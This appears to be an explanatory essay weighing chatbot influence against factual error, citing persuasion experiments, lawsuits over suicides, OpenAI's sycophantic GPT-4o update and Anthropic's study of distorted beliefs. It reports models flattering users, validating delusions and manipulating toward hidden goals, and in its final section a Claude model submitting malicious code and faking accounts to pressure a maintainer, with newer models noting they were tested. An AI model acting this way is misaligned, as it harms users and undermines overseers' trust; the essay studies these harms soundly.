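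In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) repeated that result and then tried the reverse. In three experiments, 2,724 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and GPT-4o argued for or against it. The standard version lowered belief by 12.9 points on a 0–100 scale when arguing against the theory and raised it by 11.9 points when arguing for it. A version with its safeguards removed had similar effects, so OpenAI's safeguards did little to stop the model from promoting conspiracy theories. People also rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger than the arguments against it, and their trust in AI rose more after hearing them.

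In the third experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against a theory remained about as effective as before, but arguing for one raised belief by only 4.8 points. Part of the reason for this smaller effect was that in about 15% of the conversations the model failed to make the case for the theory, often because it began listing true facts and ended up arguing the other way. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations and rose by an average of about 8 points in the rest.

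This gives a rough way to separate influence from error, by asking whether correct facts would have prevented the harm. When the model did argue for a conspiracy theory, truthful arguments had about two-thirds of the original effect. By that test, about a third of the effect came from error and the rest from influence. The split is approximate because the model's claims were more accurate under the new instruction but not perfect. Costello and colleagues call the remaining technique paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression.

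The new beliefs were at least easy to reverse. After the experiment, the researchers told participants that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell to slightly below its starting level. But most misled people can't expect a correction as immediate or complete as this one.

People can also partly discount a chatbot they distrust. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to correct economic misconceptions held by 2,144 Americans. Telling them beforehand that it was biased against their party made its corrections 28% less effective.

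### Manipulative tactics and their results

Most of the persuasion in these experiments came from arguments, some of them bad. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied manipulation more directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and measured separately how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether people then changed their beliefs or behavior.

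All the conversations were with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal such as winning support for a policy or steering money into a particular fund. The researchers told it to use manipulative tactics with one group and to pursue the same goal without deceiving anyone in another. A third group read one-sided cards instead of talking to a chatbot, so the researchers could compare the chatbot's effect with that of reading biased material.

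The researchers looked for eight manipulative tactics in the model's replies, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises and false urgency. They did this only for the policy conversations, where they had checked that their automated method worked. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given a goal but no such instructions.

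Yet the extra manipulation made little difference. On public policy, both versions of the chatbot were better than the cards at changing beliefs and getting people to agree to sign a petition, with no significant difference between the two. On finance, where the chatbot was most effective, both versions made people more likely to reverse their view and to stake a small bonus on their chosen investment. The manipulative version did better only at strengthening views that people already leaned towards or were neutral about.

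The chatbot was least effective on health, where the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. However, the health cards took the form of customer reviews and may have been unusually convincing. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures.

Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in beliefs and behaviour. Disparaging other people and making participants doubt their surroundings were associated with more change in beliefs. These are only correlations, and a model might appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting. But they suggest that counting manipulative phrases is a poor measure of a chatbot's influence.

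For ethical reasons, the researchers used fictitious funds and food supplements and kept the sums small. They also note that they did not study companionship, mental health or romance, the settings closest to Roose's conversation with Sydney.

### From opinions to actions

Roose worried about what chatbots might persuade people to do, and people don't always act on a change of opinion. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults whether they would sign a real petition, on subjects from nuclear weapons to the protection of trees. A signature counted only if the person entered their name and email address on a separate page. A conversation with a chatbot raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second, or about 20 extra signatures for every 100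 participants in the second study.

The setups that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their minds, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. The most effective strategy let the model choose freely among all the techniques, including emotional appeals, warnings of future regret and step-by-step commitments. This limits what can be concluded about behavior from the *Science* results, and it makes Sydney's emotional style look more relevant than the opinion studies would suggest.

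The chatbot increased petition signing mostly among people who already supported the cause, so it was mostly getting them to act on their views rather than changing their minds. That makes the result weaker evidence of persuasion, but not necessarily more reassuring. A chatbot might also prompt someone already inclined towards a harmful act to carry it out, though signing a petition is very different from doing that.

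Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found a similar result for donations. In their contest between AI and human experts, they offered people the chance to give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with a control conversation, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers had to work by text, which probably suits a chatbot better.

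A shopping experiment comes closest to the commercial pressures of an ordinary chatbot. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 26.8% of participants picked a sponsored product when a chatbot only put such products first, which was not significantly more than with a search page. Disclosure, the usual remedy for advertising, did little to protect participants when the chatbot actively promoted the products. In that case 55.5% picked one, even though the products were labelled "Sponsored" and participants knew that some would be promoted. The figure was lower, at 40.7%, when the chatbot was instructed to hide its persuasive intent.

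### How long the effects last

In the *Science* study, 36–42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the contest with experts, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 to 1.9 pp among participants who answered again five to ten months later. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 pp to a level too small to detect. The researchers also could not detect any effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the fundraising conversations.

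A single conversation has a small effect on political opinions. How much this matters depends on how often people have such conversations, and there is good reason to doubt that many would choose to argue with a chatbot about public policy for 14 minutes, the typical length in the contest's opinion experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues call this perhaps the most important constraint on AI persuasion in the real world.

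The constraint is weaker for someone who already talks to a chatbot every evening about their own life, as with the AI companions Beth Barnes had in mind. These experiments measured the effect of a few minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot, usually one instructed to persuade. None followed a user through months of conversation with a chatbot they had come to trust.

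## Harm in ordinary use: influence and factual error compared

Outside the laboratory, many people talk to one chatbot for months and come to trust it. The evidence about them is mainly court complaints, company statements and automated analyses of private conversations. This evidence is weaker than an experiment for establishing cause, but it addresses the two premises of Roose's argument that experiments could not test: that influence will do serious harm, and that this harm will exceed the harm from errors.

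### The lawsuits over deaths

Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he had been having sexualized conversations with a chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character. Garcia alleged that his attachment to such chatbots led to his death. The judge let most of her claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

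In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case and several others. They did not disclose the terms, and the filings do not admit liability. The court dismissed her suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No jury considered whether the chatbot had caused the death. Character.AI had already announced a ban on open-ended chats for users under 18, and in October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

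*Raine v. OpenAI* is still open. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025, and his parents sued that August. They allege that ChatGPT cut him off from his family, gave him information about suicide methods and acted as his "suicide coach". Fortune (2025) reported that he mentioned suicide 213 times in his chats and the chatbot mentioned it 1,275 times. These counts don't distinguish encouragement from help, because a reply that recommends a crisis line also mentions suicide.

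OpenAI answered in November 2025 that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Both sides therefore accept that he repeatedly talked to ChatGPT about suicide, but they disagree about how the conversations affected him.

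California's courts have since coordinated Raine's case with eleven others in San Francisco. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) quotes a motion that describes eight of them, including five over the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. In August 2026 the judge was still appointing the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). More suits followed in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

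The number of such deaths is weak evidence of whether chatbots caused them, because so many people in distress use chatbots. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. Some of them would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect, and it may have kept others alive. The transcripts are better evidence than the totals, but the public has mostly seen the passages that one side's lawyers selected.

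### The sycophantic version of GPT-4o

OpenAI provided the clearest case of a company accidentally making its chatbot more manipulative. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Users soon posted examples of the updated model praising terrible ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained the episode in two 2025 posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The results of its standard tests looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released it anyway. The company acknowledged that the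 model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

This is close to what Beth Barnes predicted in 2021 about training on customer feedback. But OpenAI did not measure how many people the update harmed, and three days is a short time for harm to appear. The update also cannot explain Raine's death, which came two weeks before its release. According to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, the plaintiffs in the coordinated cases make the broader claim that GPT-4o itself was a defective product.

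Many users liked GPT-4o anyway. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### Influence in 1.5 million conversations

The best estimate of how often this happens comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It looked for "disempowerment", defined as a user ending up with inaccurate beliefs, or with value judgments or actions that do not fit the user's own values.

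Two AI models assessed the conversations without any person reading them. A small model first filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a larger model graded the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. The researchers checked the larger model against human labels, and over 95% of its grades were within one level of the human's. That is a fairly loose standard with only four levels, since a person might have graded a conversation moderate when the model graded it severe.

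The most common severe problem, found in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300), was that the conversation could distort the user's view of reality. The researchers calculate that at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe problems of any kind occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

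In the severe cases, Claude agreed with users that coordinated groups were stalking them, or told users that they were prophets. In others, it wrote users' romantic messages word for word over dozens of exchanges and told them how many hours to wait before sending each one.

These rates mostly measure the potential for harm. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They think these figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret something often don't return to tell the chatbot.

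Even these figures cannot show that Claude caused the belief. Someone who says the police are following him may have believed it for years, and the researchers had no comparison group of similar people who talked to a friend or to nobody. They saw only single conversations, so they could not follow anyone over time. They also found that the problem became more common in user-rated conversations during 2025, but could not tell whether the models, the users or the users' willingness to confide had changed.

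### How often chatbots are wrong, and what it costs

Factual errors are far more common. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was seriously deficient in 31%, and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. The answers came from the free versions available in May and June 2025, which the companies have since replaced.

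A chatbot's error rate also depends on how often it declines to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI researchers argued that the usual tests reward guessing, because a blank answer scores no better than a wrong one. On a set of hard factual questions, the company's older o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. A small version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly and only 26% wrongly, because it declined to answer about half the time. Developers can therefore avoid much of the harm from errors without increasing the model's knowledge.

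Court decisions are the best public record of errors that got past someone with a duty to check. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions about filings with AI-invented material, usually citations to cases that do not exist. It held more than 500 decisions by the end of 2025, two and a half years after the first well-known fine. The usual result is a fine, a rebuke or wasted court time.

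Medical errors can be much worse. Three doctors described one in *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet consulted ChatGPT, then replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He arrived at a hospital convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him, began hallucinating, and stayed three weeks before recovering. The doctors never saw his conversation, but when they asked an older version of ChatGPT a similar question, it offered bromide as a substitute without a specific health warning.

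A lawsuit from October 2026 alleges that an error of this kind was fatal. According to the complaint, as summarized in EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026), Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy, cut her daily dose of the drug lamotrigine from 400 milligrams to zero before she died. Her parents say ChatGPT designed the schedule for reducing the dose, Law360 reported in *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. No court has tested the claim that this contributed to her death. If the claim is right, a chatbot's wrong advice can be fatal even without flattery or emotional attachment.

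### Cases that are both

Many of the worst cases involve a delusion, and the chatbot errs and influences the user in the same sentence. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. One lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT validated his belief that she was spying on him, and another that it convinced him he was a "warrior with divine purpose", according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. A federal judge has refused to pause one of the suits while the state case proceeds, the Daily Journal reported.

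Correcting the user might not have prevented the harm, because people with delusions often hold on to them when others disagree. A chatbot that kept saying "Your mother is not spying on you" would at least not have fed the delusion. If the allegations are accurate, the actual chatbot's repeated agreement did more damage than any single false statement, so the harm looks more like a result of influence than of error.

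The Claude study supports the same conclusion. Its grading scale puts confirming a delusion and inventing information in the same severe category, so the headline rate combines the two. But when Sharma and colleagues broke down 7,200 moderate and severe cases, they found that Claude distorted reality most often through sycophantic agreement and rarely through outright fabrication. Users usually came with the belief, asked whether they were right, and built on the answer.

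A Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. The alleged advice was a factual error, but the religious language may be why he trusted it. The claim that ChatGPT gave Raine information about suicide methods is hard to classify as either error or influence, because accurate information can be dangerous to someone in crisis, and providing it is closer to assistance than to persuasion.

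The chatbots in the lawsuits mostly agreed with people who were already in trouble. Almost none of them talked a contented person into something new, which Sydney tried and failed to do with Roose.

### The two harms side by side

Factual errors are clearly more common than harmful influence, but the available rates are not comparable enough to give a ratio. One in five news answers had a major accuracy problem, and one in 1,300 Claude conversations carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality. The news figure counts mistakes in answers to questions that journalists chose, and most of those mistakes would have harmed nobody. The Claude figure includes only risks graded severe, across everything people use Claude for.

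The public record contains more deaths allegedly linked to chatbots' influence than to their factual errors. Some of that difference probably comes from how cases reach the public. A long, intimate transcript can be strong evidence in a lawsuit, while a patient who follows bad advice may leave no sign that a chatbot was involved, and hospitals do not routinely ask. The record supports the claim that influence can be as deadly as error, but gives weaker support to the claim that it kills more people.

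Influence is harder to notice than factual error. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to Claude conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions, even when they had apparently adopted a false belief. In interviews by Smith and colleagues, one person sensed that the chatbot was pushing but could not tell how. Labels that expose a chatbot's tactics as it uses them can help, though ordinary chatbots lack them. In a later experiment with 488 people, the researchers had a chatbot with a hidden harmful goal give advice, and such labels cut the shift in users' beliefs by 78%.

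People do sometimes notice a chatbot's influence, however. In a 2025 survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media, 34% of teenagers who used AI companions had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses this figure in *AI Companion Piece*. Factual errors, too, are easy to catch only if someone looks for them. The lawyers in Charlotin's database could have checked their citations in minutes.

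Whether the harm can be reversed depends on what the user did before finding out. A lawyer can withdraw a filing, and the man with bromide poisoning recovered. Some Claude users regretted a message as soon as they had sent it ("it wasn't me"), but the other person had already read it. Most Claude users who had adopted a false belief kept believing it. In the conspiracy experiments, an immediate correction undid the effect, but users at home get no such debriefing.

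### How companies and lawmakers rank the risk

OpenAI used to track persuasion as one of four serious risks in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its most dangerous models. It removed the category on 15 April 2025, ten days before the sycophantic update. Under the new rules, a tracked risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

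The decision is defensible by that definition of severity, since no known case of chatbot influence comes near it. Mowshowitz disagreed, and headed his discussion of the persuasion experiments "Persuasion Should Be In Your Preparedness Framework". Google DeepMind took the opposite course in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The addition covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. Both policies address large-scale harm, so what the Raine family describes would not have triggered either one. Neither company has a comparable category for factual error.

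European law also treats manipulation as more serious than inaccuracy. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers exploiting someone's age, disability or poverty. Companies that violate either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Act treats inaccuracy as a quality problem and requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy. Because of the word "purposefully", it is less clear whether the first ban covers a chatbot that became sycophantic without anyone intending it.

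American states have been less inclined to rank the two kinds of harm. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to have a protocol for suicidal users. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight other states sued OpenAI in October 2026, in complaints that cover sycophancy and encouraging delusions as well as dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. The states' main charge, that the company called its products safe when they were not, applies equally to both kinds of harm.

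### Systems that act

AI has advanced fastest towards the last part of Roose's warning, that it might "perhaps" become capable of dangerous acts of its own. Bing could only write about hacking. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. It also created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, trying to influence a person as a step towards the attack. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. The test was unlike ordinary use, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. But when the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that its target was a real, unrelated person, even though it often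 said such an attack would be harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they may behave worse when they think the situation is real.
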